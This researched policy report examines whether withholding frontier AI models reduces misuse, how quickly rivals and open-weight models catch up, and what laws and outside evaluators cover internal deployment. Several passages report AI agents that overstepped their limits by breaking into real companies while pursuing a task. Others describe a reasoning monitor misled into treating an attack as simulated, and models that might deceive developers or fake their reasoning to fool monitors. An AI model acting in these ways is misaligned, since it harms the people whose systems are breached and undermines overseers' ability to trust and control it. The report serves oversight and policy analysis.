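Replaying transcripts from the real incidents avoids some of these problems, because the evidence in them came from real systems. When Anthropic reran Mythos 5 from the point where it had committed to the attack, it held back about 23% of the time, compared with about 85% for Mythos 5.1. This agrees with the simulations. Opus 5 always held back at the same point, but almost always continued the internal research model's attack. The method's weakness is that each model has to continue from actions another model took, and might never have got into that position by itself.

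Monitors can make the same mistake as models. One of Anthropic's new monitors, which reads models' reasoning, would have missed the Mythos 5 attack because the reasoning convinced it that the environment was simulated.

### From "very low" to "low"

In April 2026, Anthropic rated the risk of serious harm from misalignment as very low for Mythos Preview, though higher than for earlier models. It had already seen the model take misaligned actions to complete difficult tasks, but did not think this significantly raised the risk. Axios reported that the company cited the recent cybersecurity incidents when the August Risk Report raised the rating to low.

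Those incidents contradicted part of the reasoning behind the April rating. The models broke into real companies because they were trying too hard to complete a task, a tendency Anthropic had already noticed in April. As far as Anthropic could tell, they had no secret plan or goal beyond the exercise. Anthropic concluded that this familiar kind of failure could have more severe consequences than it had thought. Its pre-release tests had not revealed this danger either.

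A rise of one step seems reasonable, because the rating concerns catastrophic harm, and a few stolen credentials and a deleted record are far short of that. But "low" is Anthropic's own judgement, with no probability attached, so an outsider can't tell how much the company's estimate changed. That estimate may change again, since in September Anthropic was still planning to assess the transcripts of the AISI incident, and METR was starting an independent investigation of the other four.

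## Does holding a model back reduce misuse in the world?

Anthropic wrote in May 2026 that many companies would soon have models as capable as Claude Mythos Preview. If so, holding such a model back can only delay attackers from getting its abilities. During that delay, the people who already have the model can use it to repair the software that attackers would target. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July, calls this period preparation time.

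The value of the delay depends on how long it lasts, how fast defenders can fix their systems, and whether attackers have another model that works nearly as well. A month is plenty for a browser maker that can write a fix and send it to every user within days, but it is of little use to a power company that has to plan an outage before it can update a machine.

### How long was the head start from Mythos Preview?

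Holding back Mythos Preview gave defenders a head start of 23 days, by the shortest count. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April, and on 30 April the UK AI Security Institute reported that GPT-5.5, which OpenAI sold to the public, was about as good at hacking. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives average pass rates on the institute's expert-level tasks of 71.4% for GPT-5.5 and 68.6% for Mythos Preview, too close to say which was better. GPT-5.5 also completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in two of ten attempts, and Mythos Preview did so in three. Axios concluded in *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) that the defenders' head start was disappearing faster than expected.

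However, the institute had tested an early version of Mythos Preview, and the partners in Project Glasswing had a stronger one. According to UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, a newer version completed the same attack in six of ten attempts, compared with three for GPT-5.5. The newer version also completed a second simulation, which no model had finished before, in three of ten attempts.

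*Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the AI research group Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks into one index. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval: 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was two or three months ahead. The gap suggests OpenAI had not fully caught up in April. It probably had caught up by July, at least in writing exploits, since GPT-5.6 had beaten Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, according to SC Media's *More Mythos-like models are coming*.

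Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, 63 days after the announcement. Its classifiers blocked hacking requests, so the head start in hacking continued for as long as the classifiers worked. GPT-5.5's safeguards were weaker. The institute's testers had broken them in six hours, so a skilled attacker might have had access to something close to Mythos Preview within weeks, though OpenAI could still have noticed the activity and closed the account.

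### When will attackers have an unguarded equivalent?

Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, so nobody can ban its users. The UK institute found that GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, was about as good at short hacking tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. On longer simulated attacks it matched Opus 4.5, from November 2025. That puts open-weight models four to seven months behind closed ones, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

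Open-weight models will probably take longer than four to seven months after Mythos Preview's announcement on 7 April to match it, because it was ahead of the trend. If it was seven months ahead, and open-weight models trail the trend by four to seven months, they would match it 11 to 14 months after the announcement, between March and June 2027. Epoch AI's confidence interval widens this range to 7 to 20 months.

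Results since then suggest the earlier end of that range. In July, the UK institute and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the model averaged 32.2% on ExploitBench, while the leading US models averaged 76.2% with their safeguards off. The US models produced full exploits for 20 of the 41 flaws, and Kimi K3 produced none. But Kimi K3 did complete the 32-step network attack once in ten attempts.

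On 14 August, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, which it had trained specifically to find flaws. The company said it would hold back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, higher than Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, but Epoch AI suspects that models have almost reached the benchmark's maximum possible score. On ExploitBench, which is more informative, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4%, according to the engineer's blog jyn.dev. Mythos 5 averaged about 67% in Anthropic's own tests, and Mythos Preview was only modestly weaker. Different people ran these tests, but GLM-5.3 seems to have come fairly close to Mythos Preview without matching it.

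| When | Days after 7 April | What people outside Project Glasswing could get |
|---|---|---|
| 30 April | 23 | GPT-5.5, similar to an early version of Mythos Preview, with safeguards |
| 9 June | 63 | Fable 5, a stronger model, with hacking help blocked |
| By July | About 90 | GPT-5.6, ahead of Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, with safeguards |
| Late August, as planned | About 143 | GLM-5.3, somewhat weaker at exploits, with downloadable weights |

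In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* rated GLM-5.3 as equal to the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. The gap may be smaller for some kinds of attack. In November, the testing company Vals tested models on simulated corporate networks. According to the-geek.ru's *DeepSeek сравнялась с закрытой моделью OpenAI в части задач по взлому сетей*, an open-weight DeepSeek model completed 73% of the tasks, and OpenAI's most advanced hacking model, which only trusted partners can use, completed 81%.

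### How much can defenders repair in that time?

Mozilla did unusually well with a head start of a few weeks. After it got access to Mythos Preview, it fixed 423 security bugs in Firefox in April, compared with about 420 in the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. Mozilla runs Firefox and can send updates straight to users.

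Most open-source projects have been much slower. By 22 May, 45 days after the announcement, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to maintainers, who had patched 97 (6%). Openwall (2026), a site for security developers, recorded these figures from Anthropic's public dashboard. By 2 November, 209 days after the announcement, Anthropic's totals had risen to 5,087 reported and 629 patched. Between those dates, maintainers patched about 3.2 flaws a day while Anthropic reported about 21.

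These rates give a rough idea of how much a head start is worth. Suppose all 5,087 flaws needed fixing from the first day and maintainers fixed 3.2 a day:

| Length of the head start | Flaws fixed | Share of the 5,087 |
|---|---|---|
| 23 days | About 75 | 1.5% |
| 63 days | About 200 | 4% |
| 209 days | About 680 | 13% |

Maintainers would have to work almost four times as fast to fix half of these flaws in 209 days. The table may be too pessimistic, because Anthropic misses some patches and maintainers presumably fix the worst flaws first. But it leaves out everything Anthropic hasn't yet reported. The patched flaws are less than 2% of the possible flaws that Claude models had flagged by November.

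Finding a flaw protects people only once someone fixes it. When maintainers are already working at full capacity, more reports only lengthen the list they choose from. A better model can still help by making that list easier to work through. Epoch AI thinks Mythos Preview's advantage in finding flaws comes mostly from raising fewer false alarms and judging severity better, which saves maintainers time.

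An attacker may need only one unfixed flaw in the right program, so fixing 12% of a long list may not slow attackers much. The benefit is greater once maintainers have fixed most of the flaws that a model of that strength can find. The curl project, whose code is among the most heavily audited, may already have been close to that point. Mythos Preview found one low-severity flaw in curl and raised four false alarms.

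Users also have to test and install each patch. Epoch AI (2026) counted about 1,550 high- and critical-severity flaws that notable organisations published in June, more than three times the monthly record before Mythos Preview. According to jyn.dev, installation is the hard part, since a patched Linux kernel doesn't help a power grid that runs Windows Server 2012.

Until users install a patch, attackers can also use it as a clue to where the flaw is. Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview built eight working exploits from 18 recent Firefox patches, and another eight from 21 patches to the core of Windows. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had built working exploits, for about $1,000 each, from Firefox fixes that were public but had not yet reached users. A burst of patches can therefore leave organisations that update slowly more exposed than before.

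When it launched Project Glasswing, Anthropic said that securing the world's software might take years, while AI would advance substantially within months. Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* raises the possibility that some flaws will never get fixed. A few months of private access is therefore most useful to defenders who control both their code and how quickly updates reach users.

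### Can rivals learn from a model they cannot use?

Holding a model back may also slow rivals, because it prevents distillation, in which a company trains its own model on another model's answers. Distillation can give the company skills that the first developer spent far more time and money creating. But it requires a large number of answers, which a rival cannot collect from a model that the developer keeps internal.

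Blocking a model's answers about advanced hacking may also limit the hacking ability of other models trained on its outputs, and Kimi K3 may be an example. Michael Kratsios, the US science adviser, accused Moonshot AI of training Kimi K3 on Fable's best outputs. The Decoder points out that Kimi K3 did well on general benchmarks but much worse on hacking, where Anthropic's classifiers block advanced requests. If Moonshot did train on Fable's outputs, few of them would have been about advanced hacking.

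This explanation is plausible, but Moonshot may have put less effort into hacking. The timing is also tight. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) dates the model's release to 16 July. Fable 5 had been on general release for only about 18 days by then because of the US government's order in June.

A rival can also improve its model without copying anyone's answers. Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 by having it attempt hacking tasks in controlled environments. Its predecessor, GLM-5.2, averaged 24.4% on ExploitBench in the UK and US institutes' tests, so the 54.4% for GLM-5.3 about two months later would be a large improvement.

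People also disagree about how good a distilled model can be. A White House memorandum in April said that models built through unauthorised distillation don't match the full performance of the original. Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, replied that this was no longer consistently true, citing the hacking ability of an earlier Z.ai model, GLM-5.1.

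Holding a model back therefore denies rivals a shortcut, but those with enough computing power and good practice tasks don't need it. Announcing the model may even encourage rivals by showing them what is possible. The founder of 360 Security Technology, a Chinese company, called its new system "China's version of Mythos".

### Do defenders lose more than attackers?

A model that stays inside one company doesn't help anyone else repair their software. A post on jyn.dev argues that banning all access to Mythos or GPT-6 Astra would take away defenders' most powerful tool when they need it most, and favors limiting access to approved users instead. Limited access solves the problem for defenders who get approval.

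Defenders without access to Mythos Preview may lose less than it seems. Epoch AI found that the model's clearest advance was in writing exploits, and that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws. A startup called AISLE claims that some small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic used to demonstrate Mythos Preview. In July, the security firm Semgrep reported that GLM-5.2 did slightly better than Claude Code running Opus models at finding one common type of access-control flaw, and that GLM-5.2 cost about $0.17 per flaw.

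A defender without access to Mythos Preview could therefore do much of the search for flaws with other models. The restriction mainly withheld help with turning a flaw into a working attack, which matters more to attackers, but defenders also need that help to prove that a flaw is real. Safeguards on public models can also hinder defenders, which is why Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate the July break-in.

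Attackers can use GLM-5.2 as well. In Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026), Jason Baker, a consultant at GuidePoint Security, said hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easy the model was to jailbreak. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the model refused none of the hacking tasks in tests by SaferAI, a safety nonprofit. In August, researchers at the security company Dream reported that open-source AI agents were used in an automated attack on Taiwan's government.

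Open-weight models are also cheap. The UK institute paid about $85 to run a long simulated attack with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, and estimated that one would cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Low prices let attackers make up for a weaker model by trying more often. At Kimi K3's rate of one success in ten, seven independent attempts would give about a 52% chance of at least one success. But the simulated networks had no active defenders, and a real security team might notice the early failures.

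Withholding a model denies attackers only what that model can do beyond the best unguarded alternative. A criminal who breaks into neglected systems through well-known flaws may lose nothing, but in April the difference was large for someone seeking a new way into a fully patched browser. In July, Semgrep co-founder Drew Dennison told SC Media that no open-weight model was close to Mythos at producing working exploits. GLM-5.3 has since narrowed that gap.

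None of this measures how many attacks the restriction prevented, and there is no good way to count them. GPT-5.5 went on sale and no catastrophe followed, which some sceptics take as evidence that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. But GPT-5.5 had safeguards and was weaker than the version of Mythos Preview that Glasswing partners had. Attackers may also take months to make full use of a new tool.

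### What does delay buy against a biological weapon?

Holding a model back even briefly can do lasting good in cybersecurity, because a flaw patched in Firefox during the delay stays patched after rival developers catch up. Human vulnerability to pathogens can't be patched the same way, and the nearest equivalents are vaccines, treatments, early detection of outbreaks, and checks by companies that make DNA to order. A withheld model might help researchers develop some of these, but trials and manufacturing would still take time, and vaccine makers have to know which pathogen to prepare for.

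A delay of a few months therefore mostly postpones the biological risk. If general release added a 1% chance of a catastrophic attack each year (an invented figure), withholding the model for six months would avoid about half a percentage point of risk. That could easily justify the delay when an attack might kill thousands of people. Withholding dangerous biological help also takes less away from defenders than withholding dangerous cybersecurity help, because vaccine researchers rarely need to build a weapon to show that a threat is real, whereas security engineers may need to write an exploit. Legitimate biologists would still lose a useful research tool.

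The delay is harder to estimate in biology. The UK institute warns that its hacking results can't be generalized to other subjects. Epoch AI found in May that open-weight models had been about four months behind in general ability since January. In SaferAI's tests, GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on biology, and it refused none of the biology tasks that had both harmless and harmful uses. Test scores may overstate the danger, since an attacker also needs materials and laboratory skill.

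If open-weight models stay that close, one company's decision to withhold a model for its biological abilities would delay the spread of those abilities by only a few months. A longer delay would require open-weight developers to withhold dangerous biological abilities too, for instance by filtering their training text. Z.ai's pause before publishing GLM-5.3 shows that such a developer may be willing to wait, but Z.ai planned to wait only two weeks, and its concern was hacking.

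## What does the law require for models that are never released, and who checks?

Many AI rules take effect only when a company releases a model, so a company that keeps one internal avoids them. California and New York have passed laws that explicitly cover internal use. The EU's AI Act may cover it too, but its wording is ambiguous. US federal review of new models is voluntary and applies only when a company plans to release the model. None of these rules requires a company to get permission before its staff start using a model.

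| Rules | Do they cover internal use? | What the company reports | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Yes | Risk summaries to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months; serious incidents within 15 days | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, in force from 1 January 2027 | Yes | Similar summaries to an office in the Department of Financial Services; serious incidents within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
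| EU AI Act and its Code of Practice | Disputed | A safety framework and model reports to the European AI Office; serious incidents within 2 to 15 days | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| US federal review | No | Nothing mandatory | None |

### What California and New York require

California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, according to AGORA's database of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The main duties on internal use apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Because the threshold is based on computation rather than ability, a company could train a dangerous model efficiently enough to stay below it.

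The law covers catastrophic risk, meaning the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. An incident counts only if the model gave expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped control. A cyberattack in which a hacker closely directs the model therefore seems to fall outside the definition, although this kind of misuse was largely why Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview.

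A developer has to publish a transparency report when it makes a model available to a third party, but not when only its staff use the model. Outsiders whose main role is to help develop or evaluate the model don't count as third parties, so a company could have thousands of contractors rate an unreleased model's answers without having to publish a report. Partners in a scheme like Project Glasswing probably do count, because they use the model for their own work.

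For internal use, the law relies mostly on a safety framework that the company writes and publishes itself. The framework must explain how the company manages catastrophic risk from internal use, protects unreleased weights, and reviews its safeguards before using a model "extensively internally". Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues point out in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) that neither state sets a minimum standard for these frameworks. California can fine a company for breaking its own framework, so a company that promises less takes less legal risk. A company can also weaken its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

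The three-monthly report summarises any assessment the company has made of catastrophic risk from internal use. The company can choose another reasonable schedule. The law doesn't require the company to send the test results behind the summary, and the public can't obtain the summary through California's public records law. From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services will publish anonymised information about incidents each year, but an internal model that causes no incident could remain unknown to the public.

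The definition of a reportable incident is narrow. Theft of a model's weights counts only if it leads to death, injury or a catastrophe. OpenAI's agents injured nobody when they broke into Hugging Face in July, so the only category that might fit is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls. The deception must show a materially greater risk of catastrophe, and it doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to provoke it. The exception for tests may not apply, because OpenAI's test measured hacking rather than deception. But the company could argue that nothing close to a catastrophe was likely. If an incident qualifies and poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority.

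SB 53 also bans materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they are reasonable and made in good faith. An honest mistake, such as Anthropic's failure in February to consider contractor platforms that lacked biology classifiers, could break this rule only if it was unreasonable.

Employees may be the best source of information about a model that nobody outside the company can see. California bars developers from retaliating against staff responsible for managing the risk of critical incidents for reporting a serious danger to the state attorney general or federal authorities. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous internal reporting channel and monthly updates on any investigation. Other employees must rely on the state's general whistleblower law.

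New York's law has no whistleblower section, but it is stricter in other ways. The governor signed the final version on 27 March, according to a law firm's alert, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) lets a company depart from the three-monthly schedule only if the state office agrees. The 72-hour deadline for reporting an incident starts when the company has good reason to believe one has occurred. Large developers must also file a statement identifying themselves and their owners before they develop or operate a frontier model in New York, and renew it every two years. A company that doesn't file faces a penalty of $1,000 a day.

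The New York office can also write rules that require more reporting, which could eventually give it more than summaries. But the law applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York.

The fines are small for companies of this size. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, while OpenAI's subsidy for Daybreak is $1 billion. A company is more likely to worry about the publicity of a lawsuit than about the fine. In either state, only the attorney general can sue.

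### Does the EU AI Act reach a model that nobody can buy?

The dispute depends on the difference between a model and a system. A model is the trained network, and a system is the model plus the software, tools and permissions people need to use it. The Act applies to companies that place AI systems on the market or put them into service, and putting a system into service includes supplying it "for own use". But for general-purpose models, Article 2 mentions only placing them on the market. A company could therefore argue that the rules for models don't cover a model it never sells.

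Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025) argues that this reading is unpersuasive. Developers rarely use a bare model for real work. When they connect it to a codebase and let staff give it tasks, they put a system into service. Under Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, the model inside such a system should count as placed on the market. Apollo Research also thinks the Act could apply when staff in a European office use the output of a system that runs abroad.

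Recitals guide how courts read a law but don't create obligations by themselves. Recital 97 exempts a company's own model if the company uses it only for internal processes that aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. But it adds that models with systemic risk, the most capable class, should always meet their obligations.

Two exceptions in the Act could also exempt a developer's internal models. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market or enters service, and a company might describe months of internal use as testing. Apollo Research argues that this exception ends when internal deployment begins. Article 2(6) exempts models that a company develops and uses for the "sole purpose" of scientific research. An AI company might claim this exception for a model that helps its researchers, but the Act distinguishes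 scientific research from product development. Apollo Research prefers a narrow reading, under which the exception would cover a model built to study how deception arises but not one that helps build the next commercial model.

The purpose matters for a model like Anthropic's Model 2, because writing software and generating training data are hard to describe as pure science. So the argument for covering such a model seems stronger to me than the argument against, provided the company uses it or its output in the EU. But Apollo Research itself calls the question open.

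Whether an internal model counts as placed on the market also affects how much regulators learn. The Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the Act, requires signatories to manage risk throughout a model's life and to guard against insiders and models that try to copy their own weights. They must also report serious incidents, even if they never release the model. But the Code requires a detailed report, covering test results and safeguards, only when a company places a model on the market. For purely internal models, Kwon and Casper expect the European AI Office to receive mainly the company's general description of its procedures. If Apollo Research is right that an internal model can count as placed on the market, it seems the company would have to submit the detailed report too.

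The European Commission has stronger powers than either US state. Under Article 93, it can demand safeguards or require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and since August 2026 it has been able to impose the fines in Article 101. It has these powers only if the Act applies, and a developer could first contest whether it does.

### What does the US government review?

The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order from 2 June, set up a voluntary review in which a developer can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, based on their hacking ability. A developer may ask about a model still under development, but the 30-day period never begins if the developer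 has no plans to let outsiders use the model. The order states that it doesn't authorise mandatory licensing.

The government finished the detailed framework in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). A month later, Conner wrote in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) that it was still unclear which models the framework covers. The Blaze's *Trump writes new rules to stop rogue AI* (2026), citing an Axios report based on unnamed sources, reports that company employees can make only limited use of a model during its review. If that is correct, the review restricts staff use of models that are about to be released, but not of models that will never be released.

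The government has also used export controls to restrict internal use. Its June order cut off access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 even for Anthropic's own foreign employees. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, accepts that security reviews before release are reasonable but objects that the current review process has had no published criteria or fixed timelines. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, calls the result de facto licensing. The episode suggests that companies can't treat the review as purely optional, though the order concerned models Anthropic had already launched.

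On 29 September, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX signed a separate one-page accord with the White House. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), they promised to monitor models during training as well as deployment and to prevent them from hacking or gaining unintended access to other systems. These promises should cover models the companies never release.

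CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that on 3 December the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month. They will set minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027 and aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by then. The accord is voluntary, so a company that misses these dates will be embarrassed but not fined.

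### What can regulators still miss?

Kwon and Casper identify three gaps: unclear scope, assessments that quickly go out of date, and regulators' dependence on what companies tell them.

The scope of the California and New York laws is unclear partly because neither specifies whether "extensively" refers to the number of users, the hours of use or the importance of the work. A company might say that 200 researchers are only trying out a model, even if they rely on it every day.

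Assessments go out of date because an internal model can change without a new version or a launch. Suppose a company assesses a model in January, then trains it further on its own code every day in February and connects it to new tools. By March the model may be able to do much more damage inside the company, although no single change was large enough to trigger a new assessment. The EU's Code requires signatories to update a model's report when its abilities change materially, but the company decides which changes are material.

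Regulators depend on companies for information because internal models get no outside scrutiny, and even an agency that can demand documents must know what to request. Under New York's filing requirement, the state learns which companies build frontier models, but not which models they use internally. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill, would let officials demand a model's code and weights, but Kwon and Casper note that its ban on non-compliant deployment would apply only once a model left the developer's custody. By comparison, US nuclear plants have government inspectors on site with live access to monitoring data.

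This dependence is the most serious gap. Lawmakers could define "extensively" and ask for monthly summaries, but the reliability of those summaries would still depend on the company that wrote them.

### What should companies disclose?

*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes a list of questions about capabilities, usage, safeguards and governance. It suggests reporting test scores after every major update to an internal model or every 90 days, whichever comes first. Delaney and colleagues want a company to write a risk report whenever it starts using a substantially more capable model internally. The report would examine whether a misaligned model or a dishonest insider has the means, motive and opportunity to cause harm.

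Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report answers many of these questions, and goes well beyond the confidential summary that California requires.

| Subject | What Charnock and colleagues ask | What the August report provides |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How do internal models compare with public ones, and how much of the company's internal computing do they use? | A comparison of Model 2 with Mythos 5, with a warning that Anthropic's most concrete tests no longer detect improvements |
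| Usage | What work do the models do, how long do they work unsupervised, and how much do experts review? | An account of heavy use for software and training data, and a statement that Claude writes most of the code merged into production |
| Safeguards | What monitoring is in place, and has anyone tried to defeat it? | A description of the monitoring and ten controls on the weights, with the caveats on six controls redacted |
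| Governance | Who has access, which uses are banned, and how does the company review its rules? | A description of the review before internal use, and an admission that contractors had worked without biology classifiers |

The report is strongest where Anthropic admits mistakes, because a company that wanted only to look good would have left them out. It is weakest on safeguards because of the redactions, though some are sensible, since a thief or a misaligned model could use the details Anthropic withheld about turning off its monitoring. The report was late by the standard Delaney and colleagues propose, because staff were already using Model 2 heavily.

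Both groups of researchers accept some secrecy. Charnock and colleagues suggest publishing summaries and giving sensitive details to regulators or trusted outsiders. Delaney and colleagues would put information about insider threats in a confidential annex, because that information could help a malicious employee. Redactions are therefore acceptable if someone independent reads the redacted material.

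Anthropic published a critical review of the report, written by one of its own models. A model can find weak arguments and contradictions, and publishing its criticism is better than hiding it. But Anthropic trained the model and chose what it could read, so its review can't replace one by an outsider who is free to ask for more documents. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested an external review, but had not done so for the August report.

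### Who checks from outside?

Outsiders have since gained more access. In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced that six people from METR had access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but cannot veto the reports. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

Such access can reveal problems that a summary would not. Charnock and colleagues describe an earlier case in which David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. The company presumably didn't know about them, so it couldn't have reported them.

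Anthropic compared the METR staff to bank examiners who work inside the banks they supervise. But bank examiners work for a regulator that can order the bank to change, while METR can only publish its findings or try to persuade the company.

In November, OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within a scope agreed with OpenAI and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. A short delay may be harmless for a report on a finished model, but it matters more if staff are using the model every day. METR now checks both companies, which should help it compare them, but a weakness in its methods could affect both assessments.

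Government testers usually see a model because the company plans to release it. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) notes that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests models before release under voluntary agreements, focusing on hacking, biological and chemical risks. The UK AI Security Institute's work with Anthropic and OpenAI is also voluntary. Either government body could test a model that will never be released if the company offered it, but no US or UK rule requires the company to offer it.

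| Who checks | What they can publish | Can they stop internal use? |
|---|---|---|
| METR staff at Anthropic | Their own reports, with narrow redactions by Anthropic | No |
| OpenAI's four assessors | Their own reports, after OpenAI removes confidential information | No |
| California and New York offices | Anonymised reports on incidents | No |
| European Commission | Decisions under the AI Act | Possibly, if the Act applies |
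| US government reviewers | Little, since the framework is secret | Not through the voluntary review, though export controls can restrict who uses a model |
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | Nothing directly; it can request an outside review | Only indirectly, through its approval of some Risk Reports and its role in choosing the board |

In practice, a company's own leaders decide whether its staff can keep using a model. An outside assessor who finds a serious problem has to convince them, or publish the finding and hope that the board, the public or a government will intervene. Publishing is slow compared with this summer's incidents, when OpenAI's agents took only days to break into another company.

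## Should the most capable models stay inside the companies for good?

Some employees of Anthropic and OpenAI doubt that their companies can ever safely release the models they are now building. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, cites more than two dozen sources familiar with the debate. They told her both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than anything on sale and were struggling to make them safe enough for the public. One option under discussion is to deploy future frontier models only internally. Another is to sell narrow products, such as tools for science or mathematics, that run on a hidden model customers can't use directly. Some insiders would go further and stop training new models.

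Mills's sources are anonymous, but people at both companies have said similar things under their own names. In September, Anthropic's alignment lead wrote that development was quickly becoming too fast to keep safe. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expects current methods of checking a model's alignment to get worse, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*.

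OpenAI replied to Mills that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," and added that the company's responsibility starts in training and covers its own use of its models. Six days later, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, announced that general releases of new frontier models were on hold until Anthropic got better at flagging misuse. So Anthropic has adopted the first course, but only temporarily.

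### What would permanent internal use prevent?

Keeping the most capable models internal would prevent most misuse, because far fewer people could prompt them. Suppose again that one person in 10,000 would misuse an unguarded model. A company with 5,000 employees has about a 40% chance of employing at least one. A general release to 100 million people would reach about 10,000 of them, and the safeguards would have to stop them all.

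A hidden model is also harder to copy. Rivals can't train on answers they never see, although a thief could still take the weights.

Mistakes are also easier to reverse when a model stays internal. A company can switch it off without cutting off customers, whereas Anthropic had to cut off hundreds of millions of them when it switched off Fable 5 in June. The company can also release an internal model later, but it can't take back answers that users already have. This supports waiting until the company knows more, but gives little support to a rule that the model must never be released.

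Mills's sources worried instead about models that learn to cheat when training rewards high scores, and that hide their reasoning or write a false version of it to satisfy human monitors. One researcher told her that models smarter than people would be able to "trick us successfully". Restricting who can use a model does not prevent this. The research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was never meant for customers, and Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) quotes a source who said that this incident started a broader shift in how the companies think about scaling safely.

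A model that might deceive its developer is still safer in internal use than in general release, because fewer copies run and one company can watch them all. That advantage shrinks if the company gives the model permissions no customer's copy would have, such as the ability to change training code. The employees' evidence therefore supports Anthropic's reply better than it supports everyday internal use of such models.

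Open-weight models have recently trailed closed ones by four to seven months, so a withheld model would probably have a freely downloadable equivalent within a year or so. After that, withholding it would prevent little misuse. Unless every developer agreed to withhold such models, permanent internal use would become a rolling delay, in which a company keeps its newest model to itself and sells older ones.

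### How far could a hidden model get ahead?

Stix and colleagues worry most about a company that uses a hidden model to build its successor, then uses the successor to build the next one. They suppose that algorithmic efficiency normally improves threefold a year, meaning that the same result needs a third of the computing power a year later. If a company's internal model raises that rate to ninefold, the company makes a year's ordinary progress in six months, since 9^0.5 = 3.

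If the company releases nothing during this time, outsiders will probably assume that the old rate still applies. Their estimate gets worse the longer they wait:

| Time without a release | Gain outsiders expect | Actual gain | Hidden lead, in years of ordinary progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.7 times | 3 times | 0.5 |
| 1 year | 3 times | 9 times | 1 |
| 2 years | 9 times | 81 times | 2 |

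This example assumes a single increase in speed. Stix and colleagues expect each new model to speed up the work again, which would make the lead grow faster. But AI researchers still have to wait for experiments to run on a limited number of chips, which could keep the increase well below what the example assumes.

Neither company claims that its models can do all of this work yet. Amodei wrote that Claude writes more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's systems, but that today's AI can't build its own successor without people, though it may be able to soon. OpenAI's progress in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, sped up sharply in 2026. Free Press Journal reports that the company attributes this mainly to long-term research and investment in computing, and only partly to automation. Still, AI contributed meaningfully to the design of OpenAI's latest models, and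 Pachocki thinks an "avalanche" of basic advances could come as soon as 2027.

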